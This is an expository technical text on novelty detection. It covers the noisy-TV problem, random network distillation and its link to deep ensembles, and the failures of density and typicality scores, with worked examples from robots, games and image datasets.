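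After the first alarm, the operator checks the screen, decides it is harmless, and retrains the detector on a week of recordings that include it. The screen is now part of the reference data, so a good novelty detector should stop reacting to it. But if the flicker is truly random, retraining cannot reduce the prediction error below the level of the noise. With the same threshold, the detector may still raise an alarm every time the robot passes the screen, and these alarms are false because the screen is no longer new.

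The same random text can also be ordinary for one system and new for another. Software developers may paste access keys into a coding assistant every day. If its reference data contain thousands of these keys, an alarm about another one is false, even though the prediction error is 5.95 bits per character. If a similar key appears in a chat with a children's reading tutor whose reference data contain nothing like it, an alarm is reasonable, because someone may have pasted a password by mistake.

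### Noise that the system triggers itself

Some noise is present whatever the system does, and some appears only when the system takes a particular action. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare the two to a television that is already on and one that the agent switches on with a remote control. The agent can get away from the first television by leaving the room, but it carries the remote control wherever it goes. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent carries the television itself through a maze and can choose to watch it at any time.

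Hou and colleagues tested both kinds of noise in a simulated maze with three rooms. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, whenever the agent chose to do nothing, a random photograph replaced its view of the maze. With every existing exploration method they tested, the agent visited fewer places when there was noise, and the drop was largest when the agent's actions triggered the noise.

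They also used a simple simulation of a car in a valley, where the agent has to explore different combinations of position and speed. Without noise, an agent rewarded for prediction error explored about 91% of them. When the researchers added an action that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers, coverage fell to about 13%. Some of this loss is built into the test, since a frozen car cannot explore. The figures come from researchers who were promoting a rival method, but they agree with the earlier maze experiment. Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

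Action-triggered noise can occur without anyone adding it. In the game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite. Each time the player leaves one maze and enters another, the banks move to random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that an agent rewarded only for prediction errors kept going in and out of the mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Banks sometimes appeared on top of the car by chance, which raised the game score even as the agent explored less of each maze, so anyone judging exploration by the score would have missed the problem.

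A fixed monitor's context includes the system's action. Suppose a warehouse robot drops parcels down a chute, and they land at random angles. A forward model that receives the robot's action can predict that a parcel will fall, but not how it will land. If the reference data contain many drops, an alarm about the landing is a false alarm.

Changes to the robot's software can then change the alarm rate even if the warehouse stays the same. A new controller that drops parcels twice as often would cause about twice as many of these false alarms. If the old controller set every parcel down and the new one starts dropping them, the reference data contain no drops. The first alarms would be useful in that case, because the operator would learn from them that the robot's behaviour had changed.

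## Random network distillation

A forward model gives noise a high score because it has to predict an outcome that its input does not determine. In random network distillation (RND), the input does determine the target, which is the output of a neural network with random weights that are never trained. A second network learns to predict this output on the reference data, and its prediction error on a new input is that input's novelty score.

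### The algorithm

Burda and colleagues call the frozen network the *target* and the network that copies it the *predictor*. Let *g* be the target and *u* the predictor. Each takes an input *x* and returns *K* numbers, one from each of its output heads. Engineers who want a detector would take these steps:

1. Draw the weights of *g* at random and freeze them. Draw different random weights for *u*.
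2. Normalise the inputs. From each input dimension, subtract its mean over the reference data, divide by its standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5.
3. Train *u* on the reference data by gradient descent to minimise the squared difference ‖*u*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖², without ever updating *g*.
4. Freeze *u* and score each new input by the squared difference averaged over the heads:

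*s*(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σ (*uᵢ*(*x*) − *gᵢ*(*x*))²

5. Set the threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs that were not in the training data, since the predictor copies the target better on inputs it has trained on.

Burda and colleagues designed RND to help agents explore, so their predictor kept training on whatever the agent saw, and they updated the means and standard deviations during training. They consider input normalisation crucial because the frozen target network cannot adjust to the scale of the data. If the inputs are too small, the target's outputs hardly vary and carry little information about them. A drawback of clipping is that a sensor reading 50 standard deviations from the mean looks the same as one at 5.

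They also divided the agent's rewards by a running standard deviation to keep them on a similar scale across games. In a frozen detector, dividing every score by the same constant changes no alarms if the engineers also divide the threshold by that constant.

A linear example shows that the score comes from the initial difference between the two networks that training on the reference data did not correct. Let the target be *g*(*x*) = 0.8*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, and let the predictor start as *u*(*x*) = 0.1*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂. All the reference points lie on the horizontal axis, where *x*₂ = 0. Training moves the predictor's first weight to 0.8 but leaves the second at 0.3, because its gradient is zero when *x*₂ = 0. The remaining error is 0.8*x*₂, so the score, which is the squared error, is 0 everywhere on the axis and 0.64 at the point (0, 1).

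The point (1000, 0), which the linear autoencoder failed to flag, also scores zero here. A nonlinear target usually helps, because a predictor that matches it near the data need not match it farther along the axis.

### Which errors disappear

RND is meant to remove two of the four causes of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list, randomness and model limits. The target always gives the same output for the same input, so what the predictor has to learn contains no randomness. The input contains all the information the predictor needs, and if the two networks have the same architecture, a predictor with the target's weights would make no errors. RND still leaves errors from too little data, which a novelty detector is meant to pick up, and errors from failed optimisation.

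In the noisy-MNIST test, an RND detector would score the second image directly instead of predicting it from the first. After training on thousands of examples of the digits 2 to 9, it should give a low novelty score to a new image of any of those digits.

An autoencoder's target is also deterministic, because the model has to reproduce the image it receives. But its latent code is too small to record noise, so noise in the image still produces reconstruction error. When Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for an autoencoder's error, the agent did better than one without an exploration reward but worse than one using RND.

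A predictor that copied the target perfectly on every input would detect no novelty. To test whether training produces such a predictor, the researchers trained predictors on handwritten 0s mixed with one other digit, varying that digit's share while keeping the total number of images fixed. The error on unseen images of the digit fell as its share of the training data rose, so the predictors had not learned to copy the target on every input.

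RND became well known through its results on video games in 2018. Burda and colleagues compared it with a forward model that predicted random features of the next frame from the current frame and the action. RND predicted features of the next frame from that frame itself, and the researchers aimed to keep everything else the same. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the forward-model agent got stuck between two rooms and averaged 400 points, while the RND agent averaged 8,152 and an average human scored 4,753. RND's prediction error did not depend on which of the two rooms came next, since both were familiar.

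The gain depended on the game. In *Private Eye*, RND scored 8,666 and the forward model scored 33. But in *Pitfall!* no agent found any positive reward, and in *Solaris* RND did slightly worse than an agent without an exploration reward.

The researchers also noticed that once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably reach, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suspect these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. A monitor could raise false alarms for the same reason. If a warehouse robot's reference data includes only two encounters with a cleaning machine, a third may still get a high novelty score even though the operator considers it ordinary.

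### Equality with a deep ensemble

For years it was unclear what the remaining error measures. Burda and colleagues suggested that each output head acts roughly like one member of an ensemble. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a precise version of this for infinitely wide networks in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so many researchers use the variance of their predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty.

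To simplify the problem, the proof treats the network's layers as infinitely wide. The wider the layers are, the less each weight has to move to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the network trains like a linear model. A fixed function Θ(*x*, *x*′), the *neural tangent kernel*, then describes how strongly training on the input *x*′ changes the output at *x*.

Now let *e*₀(*x*) be the difference between one head of the predictor and the matching head of the target before training, and let *X* be the set of reference inputs. After training has converged, the difference is

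*e*(*x*) = *e*₀(*x*) − Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *e*₀(*X*)

The subtracted term estimates *e*₀(*x*) from the initial differences at the reference inputs. At a reference input the estimate is exact, so the error is zero. In the linear example, the initial difference was −0.7*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. Training on the reference data removed the *x*₁ term and left 0.8*x*₂.

An infinitely wide network with random weights is a *Gaussian process*, meaning its outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The difference between two independent Gaussian processes is also a Gaussian process. The final error is a weighted sum of initial differences, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero.

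The same calculation gives the spread of a trained ensemble. At a given input, let Σ be the variance among its members, which comes from the random starting weights of a single network. The RND error has variance 2Σ, because it depends on the random starting weights of two networks, the predictor and the target. This is where the factor of one half in the theorem comes from:

½ · (1/*K*) Σᵢ (*uᵢ*(*x*) − *gᵢ*(*x*))² has the same distribution as the sample variance of *K* + 1 ensemble members

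The ensemble needs one extra member because its mean has to be estimated, while the mean RND error is known to be zero. The equality is between distributions over random starting weights, so a single RND detector will not give the same score as a single ensemble. The factor of one half makes no difference to a detector whose threshold is set from its own scores.

At infinite width the heads are statistically independent even though they share hidden layers, so a predictor with 512 heads can replace an ensemble of 513 networks. Adding heads also makes the score depend less on the random starting weights. With *K* heads, the score's standard deviation across starting weights is √(2/*K*) times its mean, which is about 141% of the mean with one head and 6% with 512.

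The ensemble's variance depends on the inputs in its training data but not on the labels, so in this theory randomness in the outcomes cannot raise the RND score. The score also contains no information about whether the monitored system responds correctly to those inputs, or whether one familiar observation should have followed another. For example, if a robot in a familiar corridor is commanded to drive forward but its wheels slip and it stays where it is, the camera image remains familiar, and a detector that scores single frames has no sign of the failure.

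### The Bayesian variant

The variance of an ordinary deep ensemble differs from a Bayesian posterior variance, the uncertainty left after updating a prior belief on the data. The mismatch comes from two functions, the covariance of the network's random initial outputs and the kernel Θ that governs training. Zanger and colleagues remove it by building a special target.

They use the fact that Θ is the sum of a contribution from the last layer's weights and one from the weights in earlier layers. The last layer's contribution equals the covariance of the predictor's initial outputs. The new target has to supply the rest:

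*g̃*(*x*) = ∇*u*₀(*x*) · *ψ*

Here ∇*u*₀(*x*) is the gradient of the predictor's initial output with respect to its weights, and *ψ* is a fresh set of random weights with the last layer's entries set to zero. The covariance of *g̃* is then the earlier layers' contribution to Θ. Adding the predictor's own covariance gives the whole of Θ, and the variance of the error after training becomes

Θ(*x*, *x*) − Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ Θ(*X*, *x*)

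This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process whose prior covariance is Θ. Adding the error of a randomly chosen head to an estimate of the posterior mean produces a random sample from the posterior.

The researchers checked both results on networks of finite width, with ten training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. They compared the uncertainties from 512 separately trained networks with those from one 512-head RND model, and the two sets came closer together as the networks got wider. This supports the mathematics, but the training data were far fewer and lower-dimensional than a typical set of camera images.

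The theory assumes infinitely wide networks, a fixed dataset, and training on all the data at once in infinitesimal steps until convergence. Networks in this regime do not learn new internal features, whereas practical networks usually do. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well the equivalence holds in networks that learn features, and what happens under distribution shift, by which they mean training data that keep changing, as when an agent explores.

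A detector fitted once to stored reference data meets the fixed-dataset assumption better than an exploring agent does. If the operator keeps updating the detector on live inputs, the open question applies again. The same group has also worked on a single model that estimates ensemble uncertainty and on a method related to RND that estimates uncertainty about future rewards.

### A thousand frames of static

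RND removes randomness from the target, but the input can still be random. Each frame of television static is a new input, so the predictor has not been trained to match the target's output on it. The formula for the Bayesian variant can be used to calculate how much a detector learns about new static from earlier static.

Let *a* be the prior variance at any frame and *c* the covariance between any two. Using one value of *c* for all pairs is a good approximation because random frames with many pixels are nearly orthogonal, and so almost equally unlike one another. For *n* reference frames, Θ(*X*, *X*) has *a* on the diagonal and *c* everywhere else, so each of its rows adds up to *a* − *c* + *nc*. Multiplying its inverse by a column of *c*s therefore gives *c*/(*a* − *c* + *nc*) in every entry. The variance at a new frame is

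*a* − *nc*²/(*a* − *c* + *nc*)

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, the expected score falls quickly at first and then almost stops:

| Frames of static in the reference data | Expected score of a new frame |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 |

The limit is *a* − *c*, here 0.7. The initial difference between predictor and target at a frame of static has a part common to all such frames, with variance *c*, and a part specific to that frame, with variance *a* − *c*. The predictor can learn the common part from a few hundred frames, but those frames contain no information about the specific part of the next one. Standard RND levels off in the same way, at the variance of the initial error at one frame minus the covariance between the initial errors at two frames.

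This approximation holds only while *n* is much smaller than the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a thousand frames is small by comparison. When *n* is comparable to the number of values, slight chance similarities between frames add up, and the predictor can start to learn the part that the formula treats as unlearnable. If the target were linear, 150,528 independent frames would determine it completely.

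The remaining score matters because real novelties may score lower. Suppose a warehouse robot's reference data contain 1,000 frames of a corridor and 1,000 frames from a camera that often shows static. Any two corridor frames have a covariance of 0.99, and a frame with a fallen pallet has a covariance of 0.8 with each of them. For simplicity, corridor and pallet frames have no covariance with static. The same formula, adapted for the pallet, gives:

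| New frame | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.01 |
| Corridor with a fallen pallet | 0.35 |
| Static | 0.70 |

With these expected scores, a threshold low enough to catch the pallet also flags the static, even though static makes up half of the reference data. This is the noisy-TV problem again, now caused by random inputs. Its severity depends on how much of the frame is random. If a flickering screen fills only a small corner, two frames remain very similar, *c* stays close to *a*, and the score can fall much further.

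RND's scores also depend on how many different forms the randomness can take. Suppose the advertising screen in the shopping centre shows fifty pictures in random order. After a week of recordings that include each picture many times, the detector should give them all low scores, even though nobody can predict which comes next. If the screen shows fresh static instead, most of the score remains after retraining. RND therefore deals well with a random choice between familiar inputs, but much less well with a stream of inputs that never repeat. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' maze tests, in which RND agents also explored less when there was noise.

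### Unfamiliar actions in logged data

Tests of RND on robot-like data have produced conflicting results in offline reinforcement learning, where a controller learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Such a controller may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the log, because the log contains no outcome that would correct the estimate. One remedy, called *anti-exploration*, subtracts a novelty score from the estimated value of each state-action pair. The score has to be low for logged actions and high for unfamiliar ones.

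Rezaeifar and colleagues concluded that RND did not separate the two well enough. They suggested that it works unmodified only for images and for actions chosen from a short list, and that extending it to continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, is not straightforward. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the main experiment and got the opposite result. Using a log from a simulated two-legged walker, they compared RND's scores for recorded actions with its scores for random actions and for recorded actions with added noise. RND distinguished the recorded actions about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained networks did.

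The only difference Nikulin and colleagues found between the two teams' code was that the earlier predictor had two fewer layers than its target. A predictor that small may be unable to copy the target even on the reference data, which would reintroduce errors caused by the model's limits. Ciosek and colleagues had found that fitting randomly initialised "prior" networks can compete with ensembles at estimating epistemic uncertainty, and had advised giving the predictor a capacity at least comparable to the target's. Predictor size is a plausible explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Rezaeifar and colleagues did not list the settings behind their published result.

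Burda and colleagues gave the predictor extra layers, as did Ciosek and colleagues. But Nikulin and colleagues found that on numerical measurements, as opposed to images, a predictor larger than its target sometimes matched the target's outputs on unfamiliar inputs too, which would hide novelty. They made both networks the same size.

Good separation did not produce a good controller. Nikulin and colleagues removed the estimated values and trained the controller mainly to lower its RND score, which should have led it to imitate the logged actions. With most target designs, the score stayed far too high, and the controller's actions sometimes moved further from the logged actions. The exception was a target in which the state scales and shifts the hidden units that process the action. In a small two-dimensional example, this design gave smooth directions towards the right action, while the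 usual design, which joins state and action into one input, gave noisy directions for reducing the score.

With this target, their controller averaged 85.2 on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks. The best ensemble method scored 85.7, and the best method without an ensemble scored 73.6. On mazes it averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for the best ensemble method.

The experiment on separating actions is more relevant to monitoring, because monitored systems are not normally trained to lower their novelty scores. Its results are encouraging, but the altered actions were artificial, and random forces on a walker's joints are probably easier to recognise than a trained controller's mistakes. Some later detectors apply RND to a robot controller's internal features instead of its raw observations.

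### Counting with many targets

An RND score does not measure how often an input appeared in the reference data. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, identify two problems with these scores. Before training, the random weights already give different inputs different scores. After long training, the scores of common and uncommon inputs can become hard to tell apart.

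Distributional RND uses *N* frozen targets. Each time an input comes up in training, the algorithm picks one target at random and trains the predictor on that target's output. This deliberately puts randomness back into the task, but the amount is known exactly because the targets are frozen. At a given input, let *μ* be the mean of the targets' outputs, *B* the mean of their squares, and σ² = *B* − *μ*² their variance.

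If an input comes up *n* times, the best prediction *f* is the average of *n* random draws. Its expected square is *μ*² + σ²/*n*, and therefore

E[(*f*² − *μ*²)/(*B* − *μ*²)] = (σ²/*n*)/σ² = 1/*n*

The detector can compute the fraction inside the brackets without keeping a table of counts.

A single estimate can be far off. With two targets that output 0 and 2, *μ* is 1 and σ² is 1. After four presentations, the fraction is 1.25 if the average is 1.5, and −0.75 if the average is 0.5, although its mean over all possible draws is 1/4. Averaging over many output heads should make the estimate steadier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate varies a lot for rare inputs. They therefore combine its square root with the squared distance between *f* and *μ*, which they consider more reliable when *n* is small.

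More targets also make the initial scores more even. In their linear analysis, the expected initial score with *N* targets is (1 + 1/*N*)σ²‖*x*‖², where σ² is now the variance of the random weights, so going from one target to infinitely many only halves the expected difference between a large input and a small one. The improvement was bigger in their experiments. Averaged over 100 random datasets, the divergence of the initial scores from a uniform distribution fell from 0.038 to 0.007. After training, the divergence from the ideal pattern, 1/√*n*, fell from 0.095 to 0.048.

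The evidence for better controllers is weaker. Yang and colleagues compare their offline method with the one by Nikulin and colleagues, using scores for the older method from a paper by Tarasov and colleagues. The scores that Nikulin and colleagues originally reported are higher:

| Method and source of the scores | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional RND, Yang and colleagues | 86.0 | 76.0 |
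| RND, as quoted by Yang and colleagues | 82.6 | 60.9 |
| RND, as reported by Nikulin and colleagues | 85.2 | 76.6 |

The advantage nearly disappears on walking and running tasks, and reverses slightly on mazes, when measured against Nikulin and colleagues' original figures. Those figures may be less reliable because they average only four runs, while Yang and colleagues used ten.

Even a detector that counted perfectly would flag a fresh frame of static as new, because that frame has never appeared in the reference data.

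## Density scores, typicality and the opposite error

Most camera images never recur exactly either, so counting exact matches is little help in judging how unusual one is. A density estimate uses nearby examples instead, giving an input *x* a high density *p*(*x*) if many reference examples lie close to it and a low density if few do. The detector flags inputs with low density. Random inputs still set it off, and it also makes the opposite error of passing inputs simpler than anything in its reference data, such as a plain grey image.

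### From a Gaussian to a normalising flow

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian. Engineers compute the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix Σ of the reference data, then score a new input by its squared *Mahalanobis distance* from the mean:

*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The Gaussian's log-density is −*d*²(*x*)/2 plus a constant, so flagging large distances is the same as flagging low densities.

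For example, a warehouse robot's speed and motor current might each be rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They have a correlation of 0.8 because driving faster takes more current. The readings (2, 2), high speed with high current, and (2, −2), high speed with low current, are the same straight-line distance from the mean. But the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4.4, and about 11% of ordinary readings are at least that far out. The second has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 40, which only about two ordinary readings in a billion would reach.

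The covariance matrix also reduces the effect of noise on the score. A sensor with a standard deviation of 10 has to deviate ten times as far as one with a standard deviation of 1 to get the same score. But a single matrix scales deviations the same way for every input, so it cannot adjust for there being more spray on wet roads than on dry ones.

A single Gaussian fits raw images badly, so researchers often fit it to a neural network's internal features instead. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested a version by Lee and colleagues that fits one Gaussian to each class's features in a classifier's last layer and scores an input by its distance to the nearest Gaussian. Its AUROC was 0.942 with pictures of clothing as reference data and handwritten digits as anomalies, but only 0.525, close to chance, with DNA from known bacteria as reference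 data and DNA from more recently discovered bacteria as anomalies. Ren, Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because clothes and digits are easy to tell apart, whereas the new bacteria are scattered among the known ones in the family tree.

Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the data. If *r* is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest reference example, the estimated density is *k*/(*nV*), where *n* is the number of reference examples and *V* is the volume of a ball of radius *r*. A larger distance means a lower density, so a detector can use the distance as its score. The score depends on the choice of distance measure, and the detector has to store and search its reference data.

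Deep generative models learn the density of whole images. A *normalising flow* is an invertible neural network *f* that turns an image *x* into a latent vector *z* = *f*(*x*) with the same number of entries. Training pushes the latent vectors of reference images towards a standard Gaussian, and the density of an image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

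The first term is the Gaussian log-density of the latent vector. The second corrects for stretching. If *f* spreads out a region of images to fit the Gaussian, those images were closer together before *f* was applied, so their density is higher. In Glow, a widely used flow, the second term takes little computation. Each coupling layer uses half of the vector to calculate a scale and a shift for the other half, and the layer's log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales.

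### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

Researchers usually call *p*(*x*) the likelihood and report it in *bits per dimension*, which is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 levels of each value would score 8 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested the first on MNIST digits and the second on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also tried random images and images of one constant colour:

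| Reference data | Own test images | Foreign images | Constant image | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |

Both models gave the foreign images higher likelihoods than their own test images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flags low likelihoods would pass almost every house-number image and flag many of the animal and vehicle images. It would catch the random images easily, but it would rate the constant image as the most ordinary of all.

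The researchers found the same pattern with two other kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens. A Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to celebrity photographs, and one trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, gave higher likelihoods to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed the gap. However, a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

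The pixel values of SVHN have roughly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less. For a simplified Glow that stretches every image by the same amount, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the gap in average log-likelihood as

(12.3*α*₁² + 6.5*α*₂² + 14.5*α*₃²)/2σ²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels, summed over all pixels. The *α*s depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian. Since squares cannot be negative, no choice of weights would make this expression favour CIFAR-10. The researchers call the approximation crude, but they used it to predict that fading images towards grey would raise their likelihood, because fading lowers their variance. The likelihood did rise for both datasets.

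Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute more of the failure to what flows learn. They found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in most images, and transformations that are not specific to the reference set. Changing the coupling layers to favour the content of the images improved detection.

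### The typical set

A Gaussian in many dimensions shows how a point can have the highest density and still be an anomaly. Let *x* have 1,000 independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density, in natural logarithms, is

log *p*(*x*) = −‖*x*‖²/2 − 500 log 2π

The squared norm ‖*x*‖² is a sum of 1,000 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. The origin has a squared norm of 0, so its log-density is about 500 nats higher than a typical sample's (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit).

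Yet samples practically never fall near the origin, because that region has so little volume. The probability that the squared norm is below even 500 is less than 10⁻⁴¹. The amount of space at distance *r* from the origin grows in proportion to *r*⁹⁹⁹, while the density falls in proportion to exp(−*r*²/2). Their product peaks at *r* = √999, or about 31.6, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around that distance, called the distribution's *typical set*.

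Now let a detector flag the 1% of ordinary samples with the lowest density, which are those with a squared norm above about 1,107:

| Input | Squared norm | Log-density relative to the origin | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin | 0 | 0 | No |
| A typical sample with every entry halved | 250 | −125 | No |
| A typical sample | 1,000 | −500 | No |
| A typical sample with every entry doubled | 4,000 | −2,000 | Yes |

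The halved sample corresponds to a photograph faded towards grey, and the doubled one to a photograph with extra noise. They are equally foreign to the distribution, but the detector catches only the noisy one. It misses simple new inputs and raises false alarms on familiar random ones because its score adds up how unpredictable each part of the input is. That total is high for random inputs and low for simple ones, whether or not they are new.

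Nearest-neighbour distances have the same weakness. Two samples from this Gaussian are usually about 45 apart, while the origin is only about 32 from each of them, so the origin scores as less novel than the samples do. Prediction errors have this weakness too. Yamaç and colleagues' autoencoder rebuilt the blurred photographs very well, and a forward model would probably make only small errors on the black frames from a camera with its lens cap on.

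### Likelihood ratios and compressed length

The house numbers' novelty does affect their likelihood. If new inputs have a distribution *r*, the average number of bits needed to encode them under the model is, as with the access keys, their entropy *H*(*r*) plus a divergence *D*(*r* ‖ *p*) that measures how poorly the model fits them. A Glow model trained on SVHN itself averaged 2.057 bits per value on the house numbers, so their entropy cannot be much higher than that. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389, so its poor fit accounts for at least 0.33 bits per value, or about 1,000 bits per image. The total was still lower than for CIFAR-10's own images because house numbers have so little entropy.

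A detector could score only the poor fit if it knew *r*, but nobody knows the distribution of future anomalies. Several corrections from 2019 put a substitute in its place. Ren and colleagues train a second, *background* model *p*₀ on reference data in which they have replaced a random share of the values, usually 10 to 20%. The replacements damage an image's specific content but leave general properties, such as the amount of black background, mostly intact. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

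LLR(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*)

and a low ratio counts as novel. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

With clothing as reference data and digits as anomalies, the ratio raised a PixelCNN-type model's AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. The plain likelihood had depended heavily on the proportion of black pixels (correlation 0.85). For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The gain was smaller for the bacteria, from 0.626 to 0.755. That test was more realistic, because the anomalies were bacteria that biologists had discovered after the reference set's cut-off date. The method also relies partly on anomalies, since the researchers used a separate set of foreign examples to choose how many values to replace.

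A purely random image should get a very low ratio if the reference data contain no noise, because the background model has trained on random replacements and the main model has not. The ratio works less well on random data that are familiar. If a coding assistant's reference data are full of access keys, the main model needs 5.95 bits for each character of a key. The background model also needs 5.95 bits, because replacing some characters of a random key produces another random key. The entropy cancels, as intended, and the ratio is zero. But ordinary prose has a positive ratio, because the replacements spoil its spelling and grammar, so a familiar key still looks less ordinary than prose.

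Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use a file compressor in place of the background model. Their score is

*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

with both terms in bits per dimension, where *L*(*x*) is the length of the losslessly compressed image. This is a likelihood ratio too, because a compressor that stores an image in *L* bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2^(−*L*). A high score means that a general-purpose compressor handles the image better than a model trained on the reference data.

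The researchers had noticed that an image's compressed length almost determines its likelihood, with a correlation between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. When they averaged the pixels of random images over larger and larger blocks, until each image had a single colour, the likelihood rose at every step. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later reported a similarly strong effect of complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

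No compressor can store uniform random pixels in much less than 8 bits per value. The CIFAR-10 model in the earlier table needed 15.773 bits, so a random image would score around 7.8 and the detector would flag it. If the reference data contained plenty of static, a good model would also need about 8 bits, and the static would score near zero. A familiar photograph scores below zero, because the model predicts it better than the compressor does. Familiar static would therefore score higher than the photographs, much like the access key among prose.

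### Typicality tests

A different correction keeps the likelihood but flags values that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take a batch of *M* inputs and flag it if

|(1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − *H*| > *ε*

*H* is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, and *ε* comes from repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out ordinary data. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a single-input version of this test flags the origin and the halved sample as well as the doubled one.

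On real images, the test needed batches. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of ordinary batches. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs from other categories, even with 150 images in each batch. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were so similar to those of the faces that no batch size could separate them reliably. A robot could pool consecutive camera frames into a batch, but this would delay the alarm, and neighbouring frames are not independent samples.

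Serrà and colleagues tested a two-sided score on single images, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs:

| Anomalous images | Log-likelihood | Two-sided | Minus compressed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Pure noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

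Neither correction lost any ability to detect pure noise. This is correct here because CIFAR-10 contains no static, so a random image is new to the model. For the same reason, the test could not show what would happen to noise that belongs to the reference data. The paper's comparison with other published methods also needs care, because it lists 0.420 for typicality on house numbers among the AUROCs, apparently taken from the 42% of flagged pairs.

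Typicality tests can fail badly when ordinary inputs differ in randomness. Suppose half of a robot's reference frames show a corridor, at 3 bits per value, and the other half show static, at 8 bits. The average is 5.5 bits, so every reference frame is 2.5 bits away from it. A corridor frame with a fallen pallet might need 4 bits, which is only 1.5 bits from the average, so the test would rate it as more typical than any reference frame.

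### The choice of coordinates

All of these scores except the ratios share a problem that a better model cannot solve. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that an anomaly should remain an anomaly when someone records the same data in another form without losing information. Density violates this principle. If *f* is an invertible change of coordinates, then

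*p*_new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

so density falls wherever *f* spreads points apart and rises wherever it squeezes them together.

A one-dimensional signal is enough to show the effect. Let a microphone record amplitudes *x* between 0 and 1 with density 2*x*, so that quiet sounds are rare. An engineer could just as well store the power, *x*², or square that again:

| Stored quantity | Density at a quiet sound (*x* = 0.1) | Density at a loud sound (*x* = 0.9) |
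|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 |
| *x*⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

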